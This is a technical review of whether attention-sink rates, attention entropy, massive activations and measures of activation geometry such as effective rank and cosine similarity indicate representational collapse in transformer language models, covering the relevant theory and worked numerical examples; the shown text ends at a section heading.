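# Attention concentration and activation geometry as indicators of model degeneration

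## What the signals measure and what degeneration can mean

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, represents text as vectors of numbers and transforms them in steps to predict how the text continues. Anyone with the model's weights can record the intermediate vectors and compute summary statistics from them, including two families called attention concentration and activation geometry. Attention is the mechanism by which one part of a text influences the processing of another, and its concentration is the degree to which it falls on a single position, usually the first. Activation geometry is the arrangement of the vectors in space, particularly the number of directions along which they vary. Some researchers have read strong concentration, or variation along only a few directions, as a sign that a model's representations have degenerated, meaning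 that the vectors no longer preserve distinctions the model depends on.

Do these signals indicate that representations have collapsed, or are they just as common in models that work well? And could someone auditing a finished model rely on them instead of behavioural tests, which judge a model by its outputs? A correlation with collapse would not be enough for an auditor, because a statistic that tracks collapse closely across one laboratory's training runs may still be of little use to someone who has one saved copy of the weights, no record of its training and no agreed threshold for raising an alarm.

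### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each one in a table of embeddings. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there, so that if $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathcal{F}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

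Each token's running sum is called its residual stream, and each number in that sum is an activation. The update $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

Attention runs in several parallel copies called heads. In each head, learned matrices turn the vector of token $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of length $d_h$. The score of token $j$ for token $i$ is $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$. In models that write from left to right, a mask removes every later token, and the softmax function converts the remaining scores into weights:

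$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j.$$

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so each row of $A$ sums to one. A head therefore cannot give zero weight to everything, even when no earlier text helps with the prediction. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) likens this constraint to "a budget of exactly one".

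A token with a large attention weight can still contribute little to the head's output $o_i$, because the head multiplies each weight by a value vector when computing that output. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B are much shorter than the average for other tokens. A weight of 0.80 on a very short vector can add less to the output than a weight of 0.05 on a vector of ordinary length.

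### Where the two questions come from

The word "degeneration" has been applied to geometry since Gao, He and colleagues (2019) published *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They trained a standard Transformer to translate English into German and found that its word embeddings crowded into a narrow cone, with almost every pair pointing in broadly the same direction. They called this the representation degeneration problem and treated it as a defect, arguing that it limits what a model can express. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that beyond the bottom two layers of Llama-2-7B, heads direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. They named such tokens attention sinks, and their experiments showed that the models depended on this pattern, even though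 it looked like a malfunction. Whether such patterns indicate damage or normal operation has been an open question since. Anyone with a model's weights and some sample text can compute them, which led to the question of whether auditors could use them instead of testing the model.

Xiao and colleagues studied chatbots that run for a very long time. These chatbots store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, and a simple way to limit memory is to keep only the most recent ones. With the last 1,024 tokens in the cache, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book (perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, so lower is better). With the first four tokens and the last 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the four opening tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues explain that softmax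 forces the model to assign all of its attention weight even when no token is useful to attend to, and that the excess goes to the earliest tokens because nearly all later tokens can attend to them during training.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, linked the concentration to the residual stream. They define a massive activation as one whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's vectors. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) classifies a whole model as having massive activations if its largest value passes both thresholds. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, four of the roughly 40,000 activations for a short sentence qualify, with magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477 against a median of 0.2. They occur in two fixed coordinates, on the first token and on the first full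 stop or line break. Sun and colleagues found that attention scores between ordinary tokens tend to be negative, while scores against a token with massive activations are slightly positive, so softmax gives tokens with massive activations most of the weight in the row.

### Statistics of attention

The sink score of token $k$ in a head is the average weight that the token receives from itself and every later token. For an input of $T$ tokens,

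$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1} \sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik}.$$

The sink rate of a layer is the share of its $H$ heads whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{sink rate}_k = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\left[\alpha_k^{(h)} \ge \tau\right], \qquad \tau = 0.3.$$

This per-layer form comes from *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). The original metric of Gu and colleagues also averages over all layers to give one number for the model. Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to find the best threshold. They chose 0.3 because it was strict without being very sensitive to input length, and they advise using a fixed length for comparisons, such as 64 tokens.

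Length matters because early tokens have few positions to attend to. The first token always gives itself a weight of one, and the second can divide its weight between only two positions. If a head spreads its attention evenly, its score for the first token is the average of $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots, \tfrac1T$. That score is 0.07 at 64 tokens, well below the threshold, but 0.34 at eight tokens, which is high enough for the head to count as a sink. The content of the input matters too. For LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues report a sink rate of 99% on natural text and 0% on a single token repeated 64 times. A sink rate therefore describes a model on a particular probe set, the fixed collection of inputs used for the measurement.

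Attention entropy describes how widely a head spreads one row of weights:

$$H(A_i) = -\sum_{j} A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}.$$

Suppose a row over five tokens is (0.80, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). The large weight contributes $-0.80 \ln 0.80 = 0.18$ and each small one contributes $-0.05 \ln 0.05 = 0.15$, so the row's entropy is 0.78 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). An even row would have the maximum entropy, $\ln 5 = 1.61$. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues average the entropy over all rows of a head and call the result a mixing score.

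Entropy does not depend on which token takes the large weight. A head that puts 0.80 on the immediately preceding word, as many useful heads might, has the same entropy, 0.78 nats, as one that puts 0.80 on the first token. A row can also reach the usual sink threshold while its entropy remains high. If the last of 64 tokens gives 0.30 of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly, the row reaches that threshold with an entropy of 3.51 nats out of a possible 4.16. Low attention entropy and a high sink rate often occur together in practice, but either can occur without the other.

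### Statistics of geometry

Collect the vectors of one input's tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how strongly the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions, and their squares add up to the total squared length of all the rows. With $p_j = \sigma_j^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^2$, the matrix-based entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j,$$

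and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call $p_1$, the share of the strongest direction, the anisotropy. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, treat this entropy as one member of a family, $S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \ln \sum_j p_j^\alpha$, which approaches $H(X)$ as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Many models have a compression valley, a run of middle layers in which the matrix-based entropy is very low.

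Matrix-based entropy can be low even when the tokens are dissimilar, because a single very long token vector is enough to lower it. For example, if five tokens have vectors at right angles to one another, the first of length 100 and the others of length 1, the first direction holds 99.96% of the total squared length. The entropy is then about 0.004 nats, close to its minimum of zero.

Mean cosine similarity ignores size. For $n$ randomly sampled pairs of token vectors it is

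$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(x,y)} \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},$$

which is zero for the five tokens above. Confusingly, this quantity also goes by the name anisotropy, after Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, who found that two random words in the last layer of GPT-2 have on average an almost perfect similarity. Spherical variance, which Tokarchuk, Nachesa and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Machine Translation Through the Lens of Angular Dispersion*, prefer for its low cost, is one minus the length of the average of all the vectors after each has been scaled to length one. It carries almost the same information, since for many vectors the mean cosine similarity is close to the square of that average's length.

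A few large coordinates can dominate cosine similarity. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.99, but without the first coordinate it is zero. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the mean cosine similarity in real models into one term per coordinate and found that between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominate it. In two late layers of XLNet, an older language model, a single coordinate out of 768 supplies over 99% of the total. When they removed one coordinate from the final layer, similarities computed from the remaining coordinates explained less than 3% of the variance in the original ones. They also set individual coordinates to zero and measured the change in the model's predictions. The coordinates that dominated similarity were not the ones that most affected predictions. A narrow cone, as measured by mean cosine similarity, can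 therefore reflect only a handful of coordinates and may not show the state of the other 760 or so.

The remaining two statistics count directions, and authors sometimes substitute one for the other. Let the rows of $Z$ be vectors from many inputs and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions. The covariance effective rank is

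$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, used the singular values of $Z$ instead, in a formula that they credit to Roy and Vetterli:

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_m \sigma_m} + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant for numerical stability. Here the singular values enter without a square.

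Covariance effective rank and RankMe differ widely even in a toy case. Suppose that centred data (with the mean subtracted) have eigenvalues 97, 1, 1 and 1. Their shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.168 nats, and the covariance effective rank is about 1.18. The singular values are proportional to the square roots 9.85, 1, 1 and 1, with shares 0.767, 0.078, 0.078 and 0.078. Their entropy is 0.80 nats and RankMe is about 2.23. If the leading eigenvalue rises to 997, the covariance effective rank falls to 1.02, close to its minimum of 1, while RankMe is still 1.48. Taking square roots always flattens a spectrum, so RankMe on centred data is never smaller than the covariance effective rank. For the same reason, Skean and colleagues' theorem that effective rank is at most the exponential of the matrix-based entropy does not carry over to RankMe. In the first example that exponential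 is 1.18, while RankMe is 2.23.

RankMe in its original form also does not subtract the mean. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) distinguishes it from a centred variant, which the example above uses, and shows that the matrix behind the original equals the covariance plus one extra direction for the mean. Four equal eigenvalues of 1 give a rank of 4 by any formula. Shifting every vector by 10 along one of the four directions leaves the centred variant at 4 but lowers the original to about 2.2, although the differences between the vectors do not change. The choice of variant matters for language models because their vectors have large means. Wang finds that rescaling each token's vector before the calculation also changes the result.

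Garrido and colleagues designed RankMe for image models that learn without labels, and compared it with classification accuracy across 110 models from five training methods. Among models trained with the same method, higher rank generally went with better accuracy. A high rank was necessary for good performance but did not guarantee it. They warn that RankMe can only be used to compare different runs of the same method, and an auditor with one finished language model has no other runs to compare it with.

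### Low variance across tokens, inputs or directions

"Low variance" can mean that the tokens of one input have nearly identical vectors, that a single token or activation hardly changes from one input to the next, or that vectors across the whole space differ along only a few directions.

Ethayarajh measured all of these in the language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. He subtracted the value for randomly chosen words from each measure, since a self-similarity of 0.95 means little in a space where any two words score 0.99. In the last layer of GPT-2, where the cone is narrowest, words from the same sentence were no more alike than random words, and the vectors of one word in different sentences differed almost as much as they could. On average, the leading direction accounted for less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors. These results show that vectors can be extremely similar by the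 raw numbers and still be finely sensitive to context.

Skean and colleagues similarly distinguish prompt entropy, computed over the tokens of one input, from dataset entropy, computed over many inputs after averaging each into a single vector. They show that, under certain assumptions about the data, high prompt entropy tends to go with high dataset entropy. This relationship does not hold in general. If all tokens of an input share one direction and every input has its own direction, prompt entropy is zero and dataset entropy is at its maximum.

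Different senses of degeneration conflict for massive activations. Across 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, under 6% of the mean, so it behaves much like a constant. In absolute terms, however, it varies nearly 500 times as much as an activation of median size, which had a standard deviation of 0.3. Within a single input, it appears on only one or two tokens, which adds enormous variance along one direction. A covariance matrix over all tokens will therefore have that direction at the top of its spectrum and a very low effective rank.

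### Senses of degeneration

In rank collapse, the token vectors of a single input become nearly parallel as depth grows, until the model can no longer distinguish the positions. Dong and colleagues proved in 2021 that repeated self-attention causes this in simplified networks without residual connections. As rank collapses, matrix-based entropy falls and mean cosine similarity approaches one (taking absolute values if some vectors point in opposite directions). Entropy also fell in the example of five perpendicular tokens, but mean cosine similarity there was zero.

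In dimensional collapse, the representations of many inputs come to occupy a few directions of the available space. Tokarchuk and colleagues distinguish this from complete collapse, in which all vectors fall on one point. Dimensional collapse is much harder to see from outside than complete collapse, which shows immediately in the training loss and translation quality. This is the main reason to measure dimensional collapse internally. But results from Tokarchuk and colleagues complicate the use of such a measure. When they trained a translation model with a penalty that spreads out the embeddings of its output words, translation improved, most of all on rare words, while the vectors at the decoder's output became more alike and lower in entropy. Wang found the opposite change, called dispersion, in fine-tuned models that had become worse. In dispersion, variance spreads into more directions.

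Gao and colleagues (2019) described degeneration in the embedding table, which their model used both to read words and to score candidates for the next word. If a word never occurs in the training text, the loss falls whenever the word's score falls. That score is the inner product of the word's embedding with the hidden state, the vector just before the output. If some direction has a negative inner product with every hidden state, the embedding can move along it without limit and the loss keeps falling. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region that contains them all, excludes the origin. Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, makes this almost certain. Rare words behave much like absent ones, and most words are rare, so most embeddings drift the same way.

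As a remedy, they penalised the average cosine similarity between embeddings. Perplexity on a standard language-modelling test fell by 2.0 points, and translation scores rose by about one point on the BLEU scale, which compares output with reference translations. This is fair evidence that the cone did some harm in those models, but it doesn't show whether a cone is harmful in others. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) reports that the embeddings of BART, a model trained to reconstruct corrupted text, do not fall into a cone, and that spreading embeddings more evenly can cause further degeneration. The term "degeneration" has nevertheless come to be used more broadly. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) applies it to any embeddings that leave part of the space unused, and gives cosine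 similarity as the most common measure, although a few rogue dimensions can dominate that statistic.

Dormancy is a property of individual attention heads. A dormant head attends almost entirely to the sink and adds almost nothing to the residual stream. A model with many dormant heads may still have perfectly healthy activation vectors, because these heads barely affect them. The possible loss is unused capacity.

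Model collapse is a decline in the diversity and quality of output across generations of models, each trained on text that earlier models wrote. The definition does not specify whether or how the models' internal geometry changes.

Finally, degeneration can mean bad text. *MixCE* (2023), following Holtzman and colleagues, uses the term for output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in loops. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) attributes such output to anisotropic token representations, which would tie the geometry directly to behaviour. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) lists rival explanations from other researchers, including self-reinforcing repetition, the training objective, and words that very often follow others in the training data. It finds the primary cause increasingly hard to establish. It also notes that choosing each word at random according to its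 probability, instead of searching for the most probable text, reduces repetition substantially. This changes neither the model's weights nor its internal vectors for any given text, so the same network can write in loops under one procedure and fluently under another.

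## Theory: how concentrated attention affects representations

Each row of attention weights sums to one, so a head's output for a token is a weighted average of value vectors. Averages differ from one another less than the vectors they average, so a network that averages at every layer might end up with the same vector for every token. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) that this happens very fast in a network built from attention alone.

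### Rank collapse in a network of pure attention

Their network has no residual connections and no feed-forward layers, so each layer replaces the token vectors instead of adding to them. With one head, a layer turns $X$ into $PXW_V$, where $P$ is the attention matrix and $W_V$ the value matrix. To measure how far the tokens are from being identical, Dong and colleagues subtract from every row the single vector $x$ that fits all rows best:

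$$D = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and $D$ is zero exactly when all tokens have the same vector.

The proof follows $D$ through one layer. The attention scores are $XW_{QK}X^\top/\sqrt{d_h}$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. Substituting $X = \mathbf{1}x^\top + D$ gives four terms, and two of them add the same amount to every score in a row. Softmax ignores such additions, which leaves

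$$P = \text{softmax}\left(E + \mathbf{1}r^\top\right), \qquad E = \frac{D\,W_{QK}\,D^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}r^\top$ gives each token a score that is the same whichever token is attending. If $E$ were zero, all rows of $P$ would be one and the same distribution $q$, every token would receive the same average, and the collapse would be complete after a single layer. In general $E$ is not zero, but it contains $D$ twice. When $D$ is small, $E$ is therefore of order $D^2$, and the rows of $P$ differ from $q$ by about that much. These differences act only on $D$, because the shared part $\mathbf{1}x^\top$ passes through any average unchanged. What is left after the layer is of order $D^2 \times D$:

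$$\|D'\| \le c\,\|D\|^3, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of the weight matrices. Applying this $L$ times gives

$$\|D_L\| \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\,\|D_0\|^{3^L}.$$

With $c = 1$ and an initial deviation of 0.1, the deviation is at most $10^{-3}$ after one layer, $10^{-9}$ after two and $10^{-27}$ after three. The shrinkage accelerates because tokens that are more alike also produce attention rows that are more alike, whereas ordinary repeated averaging would shrink the deviation by a roughly constant factor per layer. With $H$ heads per layer, $c$ becomes $4\beta H/\sqrt{d_h}$ and the rest of the result is unchanged.

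The right-hand side of the bound equals $\|D_0\|\,(c\,\|D_0\|^2)^{(3^L-1)/2}$, which shrinks with depth only if $c\,\|D_0\|^2$ is below one. If the initial deviation is 2 and $c = 1$, the bound rises to 8 after one layer and 512 after two, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the deviation shrinks. The proof also bounds $e^x$ above by $1 + 2x$, which is valid only for $x$ up to about 1.26, so the entries of $E$ have to be small. Dong and colleagues call their condition pessimistic and report collapse well outside it.

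The argument also holds when $q$ is not spread out. Suppose $q$ puts all its weight on the first token, making the head a perfect attention sink. In a network of pure attention, every token then receives a copy of the first token's value vector, so all tokens become identical after one layer, however different they were before. This is the fastest possible collapse.

### What residual connections and feed-forward layers change

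With a residual connection, the layer computes $X + PXW_V$, and a perfect sink with the same attention matrix $P$ can be harmless. If the first token's value vector is zero, the head adds zero to every token and leaves $X$ unchanged.

Dong and colleagues analyse residual connections by expanding the output into a sum over paths. At each layer a path either goes through one of the $H$ heads or skips the layer, so $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths pass through exactly $l$ heads. Long paths collapse as the theorem describes, but one path skips every layer and carries the input to the end unchanged. From this they show that for infinitely many settings of the weights, the deviation never falls below its initial value at any depth. Their simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, so attention does nothing. The proof shows that collapse is avoidable, but not that training avoids it. They leave open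 the problem of finding a tight lower bound on the deviation.

Feed-forward layers have a weaker effect in the theory. If such a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor $\lambda$, then $c$ becomes $c\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ permits slower collapse but makes the model more sensitive to small changes in the input. Researchers disagree about the effect of layer normalisation. Dong and colleagues argue that it plays no role, since rescaling cannot raise the rank of a matrix. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, however, cite a 2024 analysis by Wu and colleagues, which found that normalisation can prevent rank from decaying.

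To test the theory, Dong and colleagues ran the trained models BERT, Albert and XLNet on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. Without residual connections, the representations in all three models collapsed within a few layers. Keeping the feed-forward layers did not seem to prevent this, though their inputs were then unlike those they were trained on. Dong and colleagues also trained six-layer transformers to memorise random labels, sort letters and find convex hulls, then computed predictions using only paths of a given length. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks. Long paths did little better than guessing, which fits the idea that residual networks depend on short paths because long ones make token representations nearly identical.

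Residual connections do not rule out collapse in practice. In *KiteNorm*, Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer with the original layout, which normalises after the residual addition. At a high learning rate, the token vectors aligned and the run diverged. Multiplying each layer's update by a small enough factor before adding it, down to one over the number of sublayers, reversed the alignment. As the tokens aligned, the variance across the coordinates of each token's hidden state grew, so a monitor watching for a fall in this variance would have missed the alignment.

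### Over-mixing and the sensitivity bound

If residual networks can collapse but working ones usually don't, something in the trained weights must limit how much token vectors mix. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attention sinks limit this mixing. They call it "over-mixing" when a deep network or a long input makes tokens exchange so much information that their vectors lose their distinctions.

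They distinguish two outcomes. Rank collapse means that the whole matrix of final token vectors lies within a small distance of its average row. They dislike the name because the matrix can keep full rank however small that distance is. Representational collapse concerns only the last two tokens of an input that ends in a repeated token. It means that their final vectors come within a small distance $\Delta$ of each other as the text before the repeated token grows longer. Rank collapse at distance $\Delta/2$ implies representational collapse at distance $\Delta$, because vectors close to the average are also close to each other. The converse fails because the last two vectors can come close together while the others stay apart.

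The mechanism is simple to write down. Let $a$ be the weight that token $t$ gives to the first token, and let $\tilde{o}_t$ be the average over the other tokens, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. Then

$$o_t = a\,v_1 + (1-a)\,\tilde{o}_t \approx (1-a)\,\tilde{o}_t \quad \text{if } v_1 \approx 0.$$

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats $1-a$ as an implicit gate, where $a$ is the attention weight on the first token. At $a = 0.8$, the head writes a fifth of what it otherwise would. The gate opens when the other tokens' scores outweigh the first token's, so a head can write almost nothing on most inputs and be active on a few.

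A toy network shows how much concentrated attention can matter over many layers. In this network, every token gives weight $a$ to a first token with a zero value vector and spreads the rest evenly over the ordinary tokens. The value matrix leaves vectors unchanged, so each layer adds $(1-a)$ times the average ordinary vector to every token. This leaves the differences between tokens unchanged but multiplies their shared component by $2-a$. After 20 layers, the shared component has grown about a million-fold with $a = 0$, 38-fold with $a = 0.8$, and 2.7-fold with $a = 0.95$. The tokens end up nearly parallel with $a = 0$ and keep much of their variety with $a = 0.95$.

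Barbero and colleagues' formal result concerns sensitivity: how much the final vector of token $j$ changes when the initial vector of token $i$ changes slightly. Let $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}_{mk}$ be the total weight, over all heads in layer $\ell$, that token $m$ gives to token $k$, plus one if $m = k$ to account for the residual connection. In this notation the bound is

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \;\le\; C^L \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} \; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar{A}^{(\ell)}_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}}, \qquad k_0 = i,\; k_L = j.$$

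Each term of the sum is a route by which the change can travel from $i$ to $j$, moving between tokens or staying in place at each layer. A sink reduces the weight on every route that moves between ordinary tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, each move has a weight of 0.01. If it gives 0.8 to the first token and splits the rest evenly, each move between the other tokens has a weight of about 0.002, so the weight of a route with three such moves falls by a factor of about 125. More layers and longer inputs create more routes, so Barbero and colleagues predict stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer text. Their measurements of Llama 3.1 models and small models trained from scratch agree with this.

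The proof relies on strong assumptions. It treats the attention weights as fixed when the input changes, although in a real model changing a token also changes its queries and keys. It also leaves out layer normalisation. The constant $C$ must be at least one and must cover the largest amplification in any layer. With $C = 2$ and 32 layers, $C^L$ is about 4.3 billion, so the numerical limit is useless and only its dependence on the attention weights is informative. Lowering an upper limit also does not prove that the sensitivity itself falls. Better evidence on that point comes from an experiment on Gemma 7B, where changing one word disturbed the other tokens' vectors far more when the first token was missing.

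The bound also has no separate term for the length of the sink's value vector. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that a head with all its weight on one token adds nothing only if that token's value vector is zero. It also describes broadcast sinks, whose value vectors are about as long as those of ordinary tokens. A head with a broadcast sink writes nearly the same vector to every token, an update of roughly rank one. Suppose the token vectors start perpendicular to each other with length one, and in each of 20 layers a broadcast sink with weight 0.8 adds 0.8 times the same unit vector, which is perpendicular to all of them. Every token gains a shared component of length 16, and the cosine similarity between any two rises from zero to 0.996. With a zero value vector, it would stay at zero. The sensitivity bound for ordinary tokens is equally low in both cases because their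 attention weights are identical. A sink can therefore limit the spread of disturbances and still push token vectors into a narrow cone.

Researchers have not settled how training produces short value vectors. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) considers the "no-op" account of sinks well supported, because modifying attention to give heads another way to do nothing reduces or removes the sinks. But it lists the mechanism that shortens the value vectors as one of the account's open problems.

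### One very long token vector

The theorem of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connects massive activations to compression valleys, and unlike the results above it makes no assumption about the network. It holds for any matrix with one very long row. Let $M = \|x_1\|^2$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the total squared length of all the others. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_i$ and $x_1$, and define the alignment

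$$\rho = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \ge 2} \|x_i\|^2 \cos^2\theta_i,$$

which is zero if the other tokens are perpendicular to the first and one if they all lie along it. The theorem states that $\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \rho R$.

The proof needs one fact about singular values: $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest value of $\|Xv\|^2$ over all directions $v$ of length one. Any particular direction therefore gives a lower limit. Choose the direction of $x_1$ itself. The first row contributes its full squared length $M$, and each other row contributes $\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$, which add up to $\rho R$. Since the squared singular values sum to $M + R$, the share of the first direction satisfies

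$$p_1 \ge p = \frac{M + \rho R}{M + R}.$$

For a given share, entropy is highest when the remainder is spread evenly over the other directions. With $r$ nonzero singular values this gives

$$H(X) \le -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\ln(r-1),$$

which approaches zero as $p$ approaches one. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find the measured entropy almost equal to this limit.

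If one token has norm 1,000 and 99 tokens have norm 10, all perpendicular to one another, then $M = 1{,}000{,}000$, $R = 99 \times 100 = 9{,}900$ and $\rho = 0$, so the first direction holds $1{,}000{,}000 / 1{,}009{,}900 = 99.0\%$ of the total. The entropy is 0.100 nats out of a possible 4.605. As with the five perpendicular tokens earlier, the entropy is low even though the 99 ordinary tokens are as diverse as possible. If those 99 tokens instead collapse entirely into identical vectors of norm 10, still perpendicular to the first, the first direction still holds 99.0% and the entropy is 0.055 nats.

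| Rows included | The 99 ordinary tokens | Share of first direction | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | Perpendicular | 99.0% | 0.100 |
| All 100 | Identical | 99.0% | 0.055 |
| First removed | Perpendicular | 1.0% | 4.595 |
| First removed | Identical | 100% | 0 |

Removing the first row moves the two cases, perpendicular tokens and identical tokens, to opposite ends of the scale. Subtracting the average vector does not, because with perpendicular tokens the first direction still holds 99.0% afterwards. Mean cosine similarity separates the cases with nothing removed. It is zero for the perpendicular tokens and 0.98 for the identical ones.

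The entropy reaches its upper limit exactly when the other tokens spread evenly over the remaining directions, but once $p$ is close to one, full diversity and full collapse of those tokens differ by at most a few hundredths of a nat. The near-equality in Pythia 410M therefore confirms that one long vector dominates the matrix, but is weak evidence about the other tokens. The next layer can still have many directions to work with, because in the common pre-norm layout each sublayer reads the token vectors after normalisation has brought them to similar lengths. In the perpendicular example, equal lengths would restore the entropy to its maximum of 4.605.

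Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove the theorem for a single token with a large norm and note that several such tokens would confine the matrix to a few directions instead of one. Removing the first row would then not be enough. This matters in practice because Sun and colleagues also found massive activations on the first full stop or line break. The theorem also does not involve attention, so its connection to sinks is empirical. In Pythia 410M, removing the massive activations ended the compression but left the sinks in place.

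### Spectra of attention matrices

*Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (2025) uses random-matrix theory to study the singular values of the attention matrix $A$. It varies a multiplier on the scores (the inverse temperature) that makes softmax sharper as it grows. The paper proves that $A$ undergoes rank collapse when this multiplier stays bounded while the width $d$ and the input length grow together. It argues, without a full proof, that further directions begin to survive once the multiplier reaches the order of $\sqrt{\ln d}$. When the multiplier is very large, each row puts all its weight on one token. If these tokens are random, each squared singular value equals the number of rows that put their weight on a given token. These counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean one, so about 63% of the singular values are nonzero.

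In that limit, attention entropy is zero in every row and the matrix is far from rank one. If every row instead put all its attention on the first token, attention entropy would still be zero, but the matrix would have rank one. The rank depends on whether the rows concentrate on the same token.

Li and Yao (2026), in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, develop a theory meant to describe trained models. They found that the singular directions of the token matrices in GPT-2 and a vision transformer are oriented much like random ones. Their theory then replaces the score matrix with a diagonal matrix of its singular values $s_i$, so that each token has score $s_i$ with itself and zero with all others. Without a causal mask (which hides later tokens), a token among $T$ gives itself the weight $e^{s_i}/(e^{s_i} + T - 1)$, which reaches one half near $s_i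 = \ln T$. They assume that a small number $k$ of the singular values lie well above this point and the rest well below. The tokens with large values then attend almost entirely to themselves, while the others all compute nearly the same average, so $k+1$ directions remain however long the input is.

A causal mask slows the degeneration. With all scores at zero, unmasked attention gives every token the same global average, and $A$ has rank one. Masked attention gives each token the average of the text up to that point, and these averages differ. Li and Yao measure the difference by stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For fixed $k$ and bounded small scores, stable rank stays near $k+1$ without the mask and grows like $\ln T$ with it. At 512 tokens and zero scores, the squared singular values of the masked matrix sum to 6.8 and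 the largest singular value lies between 1 and 2, so the stable rank is between 1.7 and 6.8. In the masked model, an effective rank computed from squared singular values also grows like $\ln T$, but one computed from unsquared values grows at least as fast as $(\ln T)^3$.

However, the diagonal model describes attention sinks poorly. Its large scores make tokens attend to themselves, whereas a sink forms when nearly every row has a large score in the same column. Li and Yao discard the orientation of the score matrix, which distinguishes the two patterns.

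### Collapse and protection from the same reading

The theorem about one long row is the only one of these results that applies without qualification to a working language model, and it describes a matrix, not the health of a network. The doubly exponential collapse holds for networks without residual connections, the sensitivity bound requires fixed attention weights, and the spectral theorems require random or diagonal scores. Each result isolates a mechanism that may well operate in real models, but none gives a sink rate or entropy at which a model should count as damaged.

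A high sink rate and squared length concentrated in one direction could accompany either healthy or degenerate representations. Two models could both have a sink rate of 100% in their middle layers and 99% of the squared length in one direction. In one, the first token has a near-zero value vector, so the heads write almost nothing and the other tokens keep the variety they had on entering those layers. In the other, earlier layers or broadcast sinks have already made the ordinary tokens nearly identical. If Barbero and colleagues are right, a strong tendency to over-mix is itself a reason for a model to develop sinks, so a high sink rate could accompany either successful control of mixing or control that came too late. To tell the models apart, an auditor would need at least the length of the sink's value vectors and the geometry of the tokens without the very long ones.

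## Observation: concentrated attention and low-variance activations in working models

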